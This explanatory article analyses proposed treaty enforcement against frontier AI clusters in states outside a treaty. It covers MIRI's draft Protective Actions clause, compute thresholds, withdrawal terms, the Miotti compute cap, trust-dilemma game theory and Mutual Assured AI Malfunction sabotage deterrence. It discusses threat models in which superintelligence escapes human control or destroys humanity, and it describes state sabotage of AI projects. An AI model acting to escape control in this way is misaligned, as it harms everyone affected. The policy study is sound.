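# Coercive measures against unregistered frontier AI clusters in states outside a treaty

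## What is an unregistered cluster in a non-party state, and why would treaty members act against it?

An AI cluster is a group of specialized chips linked to work on one computation. Companies use the largest clusters to train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Several researchers have drafted treaties under which governments would cap that training or ban it above a certain scale, and would keep a shared register of large clusters. A state that never joined such a treaty, or that joined and then withdrew, would not have to declare its clusters. The members would have to decide whether to tolerate a large cluster there, cut off its supply of chips, sabotage it or attack it.

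No such treaty is in force. As of early December 2026, governments have only voluntary commitments and talks. At their Washington summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue an AI dialogue and to discuss a system for notifying each other of incidents, but they reached no binding agreement (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). That same week, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and asked for practical solutions.

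There are reasons to doubt that a treaty will follow. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht argues that no large AI power has much incentive to propose terms that the others could accept. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear historical case in which major powers held back from developing a potent military technology unless they had a substitute ready.

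### What FLOP and H100-equivalents measure

A developer trains a model by running a vast number of simple arithmetic operations over a body of data, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, a little at each step. Each operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the scale of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4. The largest run it lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. It also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

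An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed, equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. FLOP measure the total number of operations performed. A limit on the size of a cluster therefore also indirectly limits how much training its owner can finish in a given time.

The biggest clusters fill whole campuses. Epoch AI estimates that the largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1,475,000 H100s, and that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw 1,246 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares this with the city of San Diego, which averages about 800. The same page cautions that operators can split a data center among many customers and jobs. This matters for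 any treaty because an outsider can infer from a data center's size what its owner could train, but little about what the owner is training.

### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) with present methods. ASI here means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the United States and China that would halt progress toward ASI, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Their limits are these:

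| What members measure | Level | What members must do |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a new training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Operations in further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibit it |
| Operations in a training run below those bans | Above 10^22 FLOP | Report it first, obtain approval, accept monitoring |
| Capacity of connected or co-located AI chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Declare the cluster and open it to monitoring |

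An earlier MIRI text from September 2025, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same numbers.

The ban on new training takes effect well below the amount of computation companies already use. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times the limit, and Grok 4 took about 500 times. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can tell in advance how much computation will produce a dangerous system. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

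The 16-chip line determines what counts as an unregistered cluster. Members would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above it, giving the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which puts the line out of reach for hobbyists, and a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to the one at a well-funded university lab. Colossus 2 is roughly 90,000 times larger (the ratio is approximate because Epoch AI compares chips at 8-bit precision and the draft at 16-bit). A single modern server rack can also be over the line. The term "unregistered cluster" therefore covers a lot of hardware that no government would think of attacking, and the argument over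 coercion is mostly about the largest clusters.

The draft defines ASI narrowly, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but under a clause in its definitions, members would presume that any unauthorized development beyond the limits is aimed at ASI. If they applied that presumption to non-party states, a state that trained a chatbot on the scale of GPT-4 would count as trying to build ASI.

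Other designs are less strict. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a threshold that triggers audits, with a network of national safety institutes able to pause a project whose risks they find unacceptable. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would build a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips on top of existing export controls. The pressure to stop an outsider's large training run is greater under MIRI's treaty, which bans such runs outright, than under an audit treaty, where the concern is that nobody has checked the run.

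### The holdout problem

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Critics of the MIRI draft consider this its weak point, because a country that stays out could build ASI while the members hold back. MIRI agrees that a single reckless project outside the coalition could negate the members' caution. In 2025, Scher and colleagues guessed that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but enforced nothing elsewhere, they thought the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to reach the same point.

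In its reply to the critics, MIRI lists several ways a non-party could do damage without aiming at ASI. Researchers could move there, bringing rare expertise. A member could secretly place forbidden work there. Companies free of safety costs could undercut firms in member states, which would lobby their own governments to stay out. Scientists outside the treaty could also keep improving algorithms. If the historical trend held, the computation needed for a given capability would fall about threefold a year, and after two and a half years one H100 could do what had taken sixteen. The draft restricts such research, but only among members. MIRI answers that a state short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's hardware advantage.

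Article I of the treaty therefore requires each member to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members against ASI development in non-party states. A member could stay out of a confrontation but could not obstruct it. Non-parties would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and later articles permit stronger measures, up to military action.

### A disputed premise

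The case for going that far depends on how dangerous ASI would be, which experts disagree about. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which a minority of respondents from leading AI conferences (38%) saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The drafters argue that 10% is already intolerable, since governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely.

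That is a good argument for a state to restrain itself, but a weaker one for using force against another state, because the 10% is the risk from ASI once it exists, not from any particular cluster. A member considering a strike would have to multiply three guesses: the probability that this cluster would produce ASI, that the ASI would be catastrophic, and that the strike would prevent it. If those were 5%, 10% and 50%, purely for illustration, the strike would reduce extinction risk by a quarter of a percentage point. That is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, but the member has to weigh it against the chance of starting a war. Someone who thinks ASI would almost certainly be catastrophic gets a figure about ten times larger for the same cluster. Someone who expects ASI to be controllable will see the strike as the leading AI powers using force to keep a rival down.

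### The nuclear comparison

All the MIRI texts rely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and acquired nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed, withdrew and acquired them too. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states lower than it might have been, which is compatible with four exceptions. An AI treaty with four such exceptions would fail by its drafters' standard, under which one ASI built by a non-signatory is as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange.

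MIRI cites North Korea, which most of the world sanctioned, as an example of how to deal with a state that defies such a norm. North Korea is an awkward example because it has kept its weapons. MIRI's other example, Iran, stayed in the NPT, and states that feared its nuclear program repeatedly sabotaged it.

Taiwan is a more hopeful case. It is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way arrangement with the United States. The drafters suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which a state could stay outside the treaty and still open its clusters to inspectors. This matters a good deal because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips.

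### Kinds of cluster, kinds of state

Most unregistered clusters in non-party states would probably not be secret, because their owners would have no duty to register them and often no reason to hide them. Epoch AI already tracks 99 large AI data centers through satellite images and permits. Treaty members that know about a cluster have to decide what they are willing to do about it, but if it is hidden they have to find it first and may act on a mistake.

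Treaty members' leverage also depends on who owns and uses a cluster. According to Epoch AI's data, G42, an Emirati company, owns the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, and OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI projects two million H100-equivalents there by 2028. If a host country in that position stayed outside a treaty that the United States had joined, Washington could order the American tenant to stop. The draft treaty provides for this by requiring members to forbid their own citizens and companies to assist banned research anywhere. Members would have less leverage over a company that runs its own cluster on domestic chips. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), runs on Huawei's own processors. A government project could be even harder to influence, because it would have no customers to lose and perhaps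 no foreign suppliers.

Non-party states also differ in power. A small country that depends on trade with the United States and China could hardly resist pressure from both, and Scher and colleagues at MIRI count on this to bring in nearly every country. They are less sure of powerful states, and expect the permanent members of the UN Security Council, all of them nuclear-armed, to join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. The non-parties most able to build a frontier cluster may therefore include some that nobody can safely attack.

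### Prevention and denial

Writers on the use of force distinguish pre-emptive force, which answers an attack that is about to happen, from preventive force, which answers a danger that may arise later. MIRI writes that states might "act preemptively" against others that try to build ASI. Under this distinction, most such action would be preventive, since a training run is not an attack on anyone. Preventive force is much harder to justify in law.

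A state can deter by punishment, threatening to retaliate after the act, or by denial, convincing the other side that the attempt will fail. Punishment may not deter a government that expects ASI to protect it from retaliation. Scher and colleagues rely on denial. They want chips gathered in known places partly so that other states could disable them, which they expect would discourage a rush to build ASI. But only treaty members would have agreed to gather their chips, and a non-party could spread its own across as many sites as it liked.

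## What do the draft treaties let members do to a non-party?

The idea of bombing a data center to stop an AI project reached a wide public in March 2023 through a TIME magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, was replying to an open letter that asked AI companies for a six-month pause, which he thought far too short. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and wanted member countries to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, members should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear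 strikes. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant conventional strikes, which the allies would carry out even if the target's government threatened a nuclear response.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* treats building the cluster as the offense, so a strike could come before anyone had trained a model on it, even in a country that never agreed to the moratorium. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy objected to using force against non-signatories, and the objection applies equally to the later drafts. The commenter knew of no treaty that approves such force unless the non-signatory has attacked first, as in collective defense pacts such as NATO. The commenter thought Israel was right to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, which someone had offered as a precedent, but pointed out that no treaty had authorized the raid.

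Yudkowsky has also defended the use of force as a matter of law. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he openly acknowledges that MIRI's draft treaty invokes force, but he wants that force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." A fair test of the drafts is whether a government outside the treaty could tell beforehand what would get its cluster attacked, and could then avoid the attack.

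MIRI has published two full drafts. The September 2025 treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its drafters describe it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law. MIRI's governance researchers published the second draft, the agreement by Scher and colleagues, in November 2025, and it also appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The enforcement clauses in the two drafts have nearly identical wording, but the drafts differ in who oversees them.

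### Denying chips and watching outsiders

Article I requires members to "assist, or not impede" each other's reasonable measures against ASI work in non-party states. This goes further than its model, the first article of the NPT, in which the nuclear powers promise not to hand over weapons or help others make them, but promise nothing about what another party may do to a non-party. Scher and colleagues wanted the stronger commitment because they think even one ASI, built anywhere, would be unacceptable.

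Article I also allows only members to own or operate AI chips, or factories for making them, that could lead to ASI if nobody supervised their use. Article VI implements this through trade restrictions. Members would refuse by default to sell non-parties AI chips and chip-making equipment, though exceptions would be possible. They would also need authorization to sell non-parties other advanced chips, defined as those made with 28-nanometer technology or finer. That technology is more than a decade old, so the rule would cover many of the chips in ordinary electronics. A non-party's companies could still rent computing time in a member's monitored data centers, although Scher and colleagues note that members could stop that too.

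Article X encourages members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party states but does not require it, because the drafters think any government that understood the danger would be watching anyway. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The clause covers anyone with credible information about activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, including undeclared data centers, so an engineer in a non-party state who had such information would apparently qualify. According to a footnote in both drafts, members might also extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build ASI.

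Article X also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. A member must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call. A non-party doesn't have to admit them, but it also has no right to invite them in to dispel suspicion. The council may ask a non-party for information, and the drafts provide no other channel between them.

Article XI sets out a dispute procedure that covers only members. A member that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. A state outside the treaty gets neither the notice nor the time to explain. The drafters took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation, and shortened the deadline because AI develops quickly. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the council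 can investigate and, if it finds a violation, demand extra monitoring, make the member give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The drafters hope that members will wait for this process before using force.

### Protective Actions, step by step

Article XII of the drafts permits sabotage and attack. A member may act once it has "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is conducting activities aimed at developing or deploying ASI, or imminently intends to. Neither draft defines credible evidence. The imminence requirement applies to the start of the activity, not to any harm, so a training run due to begin next week would qualify even if the resulting model was years away from being dangerous. The article bases this permission on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, but whether that right extends so far is disputed.

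The action must be "necessary and proportionate" to preventing the activity. The necessity test could rule out bombing when a member could end a training run by ordering its own company to stop serving the customer. But a government that accepts the drafters' premise would weigh a destroyed building against the death of everyone on Earth, and would find very few strikes disproportionate.

Force should also be a last resort. Members would first try other measures, and the article lists trade restrictions and economic sanctions, freezes or other limits on assets, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may skip these measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations."

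That exception could cover most of the cases that matter. Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit on training:

| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours |

By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 would cross the limit in about eleven minutes. No sanction or visa ban works that fast, so a member could call almost any large cluster time-sensitive. But a developer can cross the limit without building ASI, as xAI did when it trained Grok 4 with about 500 times that much computation. If the member instead measures the time until a system becomes dangerous, there may be months or years for sanctions, but nobody knows how many. The article leaves it to the member to decide which measure to use.

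The permitted means include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, the interdiction or seizure of covered chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disabling of facilities that directly enable AI development. The word "include" leaves the list open. Seizing a cluster abroad would normally require troops, a much bigger undertaking than an airstrike. The definition of AI hardware covers power supplies and cooling equipment as well as chips, and it's unclear whether a substation that also serves a town would be a legitimate target.

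Members must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements." This is a weak promise because mission requirements can override it. Scher and colleagues expect that members could shut down most data centers without much collateral damage, so they didn't require members to build them away from cities. The rule protecting the target's sovereignty is stricter. Members may not use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime or extracting resources, and may not occupy land permanently. The drafts don't mention temporary occupation.

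The acting member must publish a statement when it begins the action, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's purpose, identify the targeted activities and assets, and commit the member to stop once stated conditions are met. This is easy for an airstrike, which will be public anyway, but covert sabotage usually depends on the victim not knowing who did it, or even that anyone did. The drafters cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as a precedent for Protective Actions, yet no government announced that operation. A member that wanted to repeat it could probably argue for years that security did not yet permit a statement.

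A Protective Action ends when the treaty's monitoring body certifies that the activity has stopped, when someone verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed its clusters, or when the acting member decides that the threat has abated. A government under attack can therefore bring the action to an end, most quickly by giving up its hardware.

Other members may not treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. They also agree that an action meeting the article's requirements is neither aggression nor a justification for force. The non-party has not agreed to these terms, so the treaty does not stop it from retaliating. An ally that had joined the treaty could not honor a promise to defend the non-party without disputing that the strike was measured. It would probably dispute this, since the word is undefined.

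After each Protective Action, the council reviews whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it was not, the council can apply the Article XI penalties to the member that acted. The drafts provide no compensation for a state that a member has attacked by mistake.

### Who reviews a strike

The September treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency modeled on existing UN-style bodies, with a conference of all members and an elected council. The November agreement would give nearly all authority to the United States and China.

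| | September 2025 treaty | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Seats on the council | 15: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, plus ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Usual rule for decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Amending the treaty | No member objects | Consensus of the council |
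| After the council reviews a Protective Action | Reports to the conference of all members | No further report required |
| Who may begin a Protective Action | Any member, before any vote | Any member, before any vote |

The difference matters most when a great power makes the strike. If the United States bombed a cluster in a non-party state and most other members thought the evidence was poor, a full council could find against the United States with eight votes under the September treaty, even if Washington objected. Under the November agreement, the finding would apparently need American consent, because the draft does not require a council member to stand aside when its own conduct is under review.

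A disagreement between the United States and China, the two leading members, could be worse. China would have promised not to obstruct "reasonable" measures or punish "measured" ones, but if the United States struck a cluster in a country friendly to China, each government would interpret those words for itself. The council could not settle the argument, since neither could outvote the other. The agreement would therefore protect least against a clash between them when they disagreed about a strike.

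There are still reasons for the November design. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without both the United States and China, and that both will insist on their own verification and a large say over the rules. Scher and colleagues also want decisions made within hours or days, which is hard to imagine from a 15-seat council elected for two-year terms. Washington and Beijing might well refuse to join a treaty that let eight other governments condemn them. But under the November design, smaller members lose most of their influence, and its council can even amend the agreement by itself, including Article XII.

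Neither version requires the council to approve a strike first. The council can recommend one, but each member holds the right to act separately. Smaller powers would hold this right as well as great ones, and any member with a hostile neighbor outside the treaty would have reasons of its own to find that neighbor's data centers alarming. The ban on pretexts is meant for this case, but the council would apply it only after a strike had done its damage.

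### Could a non-party tell where it stood?

A government that stayed out of a treaty and kept every cluster below 17 H100-equivalents would have little to fear from treaty members. Yudkowsky's test is harder to pass for anyone with a large data center.

A central problem is that Article II presumes unauthorized development beyond the limits is aimed at ASI. If a non-party trained a very large medical model, members would presume that the model was a step toward ASI. The treaty's technical body can exempt medical projects, safety tests and self-driving cars from the limits, but the exemptions are written for members, and a non-party has no procedure for obtaining one. The presumption is there because nobody can tell from a large general-purpose training run what its owner ultimately wants. But it also means that a state with harmless aims can't rely on its most natural defense, which is that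 its aims are harmless.

It isn't clear which limits count. Article IV contains both the duty to report runs above 10^22 FLOP and the ban on larger ones, and a non-party would not report anything. If a missing report breaches the limits, the presumption would apply to a week's training on 16 H100s. I expect most governments would read the clause less strictly, but its wording doesn't rule out the strict reading.

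In both drafts, the head of the technical body may also change the FLOP thresholds and the size of cluster that members must declare, with immediate effect, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A non-party that had stayed under the old limits could therefore be over the new ones overnight, even if it had added no chips.

A non-party that uses a cluster only to run existing models should be safer, since the presumption covers development. Yet Scher and colleagues list the freedom to hold chips "without a protective response from other states" as a benefit of joining, which implies that a non-party holding chips might meet such a response. The member that suspects illegal training gathers the evidence, decides whether it is credible, and carries out the strike, and the accused government gets no hearing at any stage. The simplest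 fix, which neither draft includes, would be to let a non-party declare its clusters and invite inspectors without joining, as the drafters suggest for Taiwan, and to require a member to ask for an inspection before attacking.

Scher and colleagues say their agreement could have left the threat of force unspoken, as similar agreements often do, but they give two reasons for writing it down in Article XII. First, the agreement depends on deterrence, which works better when everybody knows what will happen to a violator. Second, a written clause can contain safeguards, such as the public statement and the review, that an unspoken threat can't. They add that states will act against threats to their security whatever a treaty says, and point to the UN sanctions on Iran, the Israeli and American airstrikes there in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

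The second reason is stronger. If governments that feared ASI would bomb clusters anyway, rules that require them to explain themselves and stop afterward are an improvement. The first reason works only if the clause is clear, and its key terms are not. Written permission could also make a strike easier to order, because the government giving the order could expect other members to hold back. The drafters don't discuss this drawback much.

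### Leaving the treaty

A member may withdraw under Article XV if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, a formula taken from older arms control treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over its covered clusters and chip-making equipment to an approved custodian, or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. Afterward it would remain subject to Protective Actions if credible evidence showed it was working toward ASI.

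Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the disarmament requirement goes beyond what they could find in earlier withdrawal clauses. They support the continued exposure after withdrawal by citing North Korea, which the UN Security Council sanctioned after its 2006 nuclear test even though it had left the NPT. This precedent is thin because the Security Council has authority over all UN members and imposed sanctions, whereas Article XV preserves a single state's right to use force on its own judgment.

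The drafts expose a state that never joined to the same attacks as one that joins and then leaves, though only the second accepted these terms in advance. The state that never joined does keep its hardware, which gives a hesitant government with its own chip industry a reason not to join. The drafters also mention stronger safeguards for worried members, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses. These would make it harder to leave with working hardware, but they would not affect a state that had never given others access to its chips.

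### A compute cap without a force clause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes the same ceiling, a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, but has nothing like Article XII. Andrea Miotti wrote it at Conjecture, an AI company, two years before the MIRI drafts. Developers would have to follow safety rules from 10^21 FLOP upward, and states would report large concentrations of hardware to international authorities.

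Under the treaty, a member that suspected someone of building a highly dangerous system would report the case to the UN Security Council and investigate credible threats. Members would settle disputes among themselves by negotiation or other peaceful means. They would also write and regularly test emergency plans for halting dangerous development quickly, for example by stopping a training run or withdrawing online access to a model, both domestic measures. The treaty has no clause on force against non-parties, and it leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

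A non-party would be much safer under Miotti's treaty. Any coercion would have to come from the Security Council or from states acting outside the treaty, with no promise from other members to stand aside. The treaty's weakness is that each permanent member of the Council can veto action, so one that stayed out of the treaty, or wanted to protect a friendly state, could block the only route the text provides. The treaty avoids the problem of a member acting on bad evidence, but it might leave members with no agreed response even when the evidence is sound.

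### The argument that little enforcement is needed

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes as an example of enforcement that a treaty could probably do without. The paper argues against the United States racing to build ASI before China. It accepts the premises behind such a race, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. It argues that, on these premises, a race would risk war, loss of control over the ASI, and a dangerous concentration of power at home, so a government that understood these risks would prefer that nobody raced.

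In game theory this is a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to cooperate too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate it with numbers. Two states get 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table has that last pair the wrong way round, but this version matches their description.)

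With these payoffs, restraint might require little trust. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, a state that also holds back can expect 10*p*, while a state that races can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so a government would need to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

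The result depends heavily on the payoffs, however, and another example in the same paper gives the opposite result. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would not build one. Katzke and Futerman reply that this leaves out the dangers of war and of upheaval at home, which make racing less attractive. That seems right, but nobody knows how much less, and the confidence a real government would need could be almost anywhere between the thresholds in the two examples.

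Their conclusion on enforcement also keeps more of Yudkowsky's position than it first appears to. They write that once political leaders understood the danger, the specter of conflict "may be enforcement enough." Governments would still expect their rivals to use force, even without a treaty clause providing for it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the 2025 proposal for deterrence by sabotage, builds on a similar expectation.

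Katzke and Futerman disagree with MIRI mainly about what kind of state stays out. Their trust dilemma model has two informed governments that both see the race as a disaster, so a treaty between them might need little more than reassurance. MIRI's Scher and colleagues want deterrence to hold even for governments that wrongly see a recklessly built ASI as beneficial. Such a government has no reason to hold back just because others do. It is also a likely candidate to refuse the treaty, so the trust dilemma is least useful for understanding the kind of non-party that would most worry members.

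## Can the threat of sabotage deter a state from building superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argued that great powers would sabotage any project that seemed about to give a rival sole control of ASI, and that the threat of sabotage would deter governments from attempting one. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

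A coalition that threatened to sabotage a non-party's cluster would rely on the same mechanism as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). But the debate over MAIM is mostly about the United States and China, which could each sabotage the other's projects. If the threat would not work between those two, a coalition can't assume that it would deter a state outside the treaty.

### The argument, step by step

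The argument begins with the danger to everyone without ASI. A state that controlled ASI could develop new weapons faster than any rival, and might find a way to disarm a nuclear power. If the state lost control of it, the ASI could destroy the state's rivals as well. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises would not help, since a pledge from Washington to use its ASI peacefully would not make Russia, for example, feel safe.

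Another premise is that frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also thought, in 2025, that most AI companies had lax security and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Rivals can therefore detect a project early and act against it. If they have both the motive and the means, they will disrupt it rather than wait, and a government that foresees this has less reason to start.

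Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers to hostilities that extend beyond AI. Escalating in steps gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild measure is enough.

They think the great powers are already more or less in this situation, and they propose ways to make it less dangerous. Governments would build data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would discuss the escalation ladder in advance to limit misunderstandings, and would let rivals inspect their data centers, partly so that nobody attacked one that only ran a consumer chatbot. They would also avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a serious escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that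 if hardening made projects resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

The name invites a comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the two work differently:

| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | Sabotage of AI projects (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | A bid for sole control of ASI |
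| What the other side does | Retaliates after the attack | Disrupts the project before it succeeds |
| Why a state holds back | It expects to be destroyed in return | It expects the project to fail |
| Whether the responder must know who attacked it | Yes, in order to retaliate | No, because nobody has attacked it |

MAIM is thus mainly deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, not to the standoff with Moscow. The comparison is awkward because a state that has to keep disrupting a program has evidently not deterred it.

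### Is losing the project enough of a deterrent?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organization, made what is probably the simplest objection to MAIM. A government loses its ASI program whether it gives the program up or goes ahead and suffers sabotage, so it might as well try to build ASI.

Some algebra shows when this objection holds. Let *s* be the probability that sabotage succeeds, *G* the gain from ASI, and *K* what the state loses in an attack besides the program itself. If giving up is worth zero, trying is worth (1 − *s*)*G* − *sK*, and the state will try whenever *s* is less than *G*/(*G* + *K*). *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026), which models how alliances decide to retaliate, derives a condition of the same form for a state considering an attack.

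If the state would lose nothing from an attack (*K* = 0), any chance of success justifies trying to build ASI, which is the RAND objection. If the state values ASI at ten times what it would lose from an attack, rivals have to stop the project at least 91% of the time to deter it. If the value and the loss are equal, 50% is enough.

There is little evidence on how well sabotage works, and it is not very encouraging. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), argues that sabotage would mostly cause delay, since developers monitor training closely and can restart from an earlier saved version. He also reports that in tabletop exercises, people playing the American and Chinese governments commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides kept making progress, more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted development.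 He cautions that the sample is small and that the results depend on the designers' guesses about how sabotage works.

Rivals could instead raise *K* by threatening things other than the AI project. Abecassis expects they would have to, because a delay is a small loss to risk for a chance at world dominance. But that would be deterrence by punishment, which relies on the most severe measures and is more likely to start a war.

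Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that will not stop. Rivals could push the state toward safer methods by threatening to sabotage the most dangerous ones. The state would also have to spend money on defenses instead of research. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would learn its intentions and could consider "sober next steps." Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that any state would press on against such a response.

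Most of this reply argues only that sabotage would slow a determined state and make it more careful, which falls short of deterrence. Those effects would still be very valuable, especially if others used the time to negotiate. But the claim that the state would give up altogether depends on those unspecified next steps, which suggests that denial alone isn't expected to be enough.

### Red lines

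A threat also needs a red line, an act that will bring a response. Abecassis sets seven conditions for successful deterrence, and three concern this line: the target can't reach the forbidden result without crossing it, the threatening state can see when the target crosses it, and both know in advance where it is. The other four are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the target's losses would outweigh its gain, and that the prospect of losses can influence the target at all.

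Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion," in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. He expects this to take months and to be visible from outside. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for rivals to notice and respond, and that it is the latest point at which they could respond. The recursion may also have no clear beginning, because AI takes over research a little at a time. A government could therefore keep advancing in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

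Drawing the line earlier, based on what a model can do, is difficult. Training a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers often can't predict a new model's abilities, which can improve further after training, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular because the threat depends on a line that nobody can monitor without the inspections.

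In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja write that most projections put the time from a recursion to ASI at months to years. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives a similar example: Russia does not know exactly which incursions would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian jet or drone, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

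These examples show that a line can be vague about degree. They are less helpful when nobody can tell whether anything has happened. Both governments would notice a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace, but not a research team relying on AI a bit more than it did last month.

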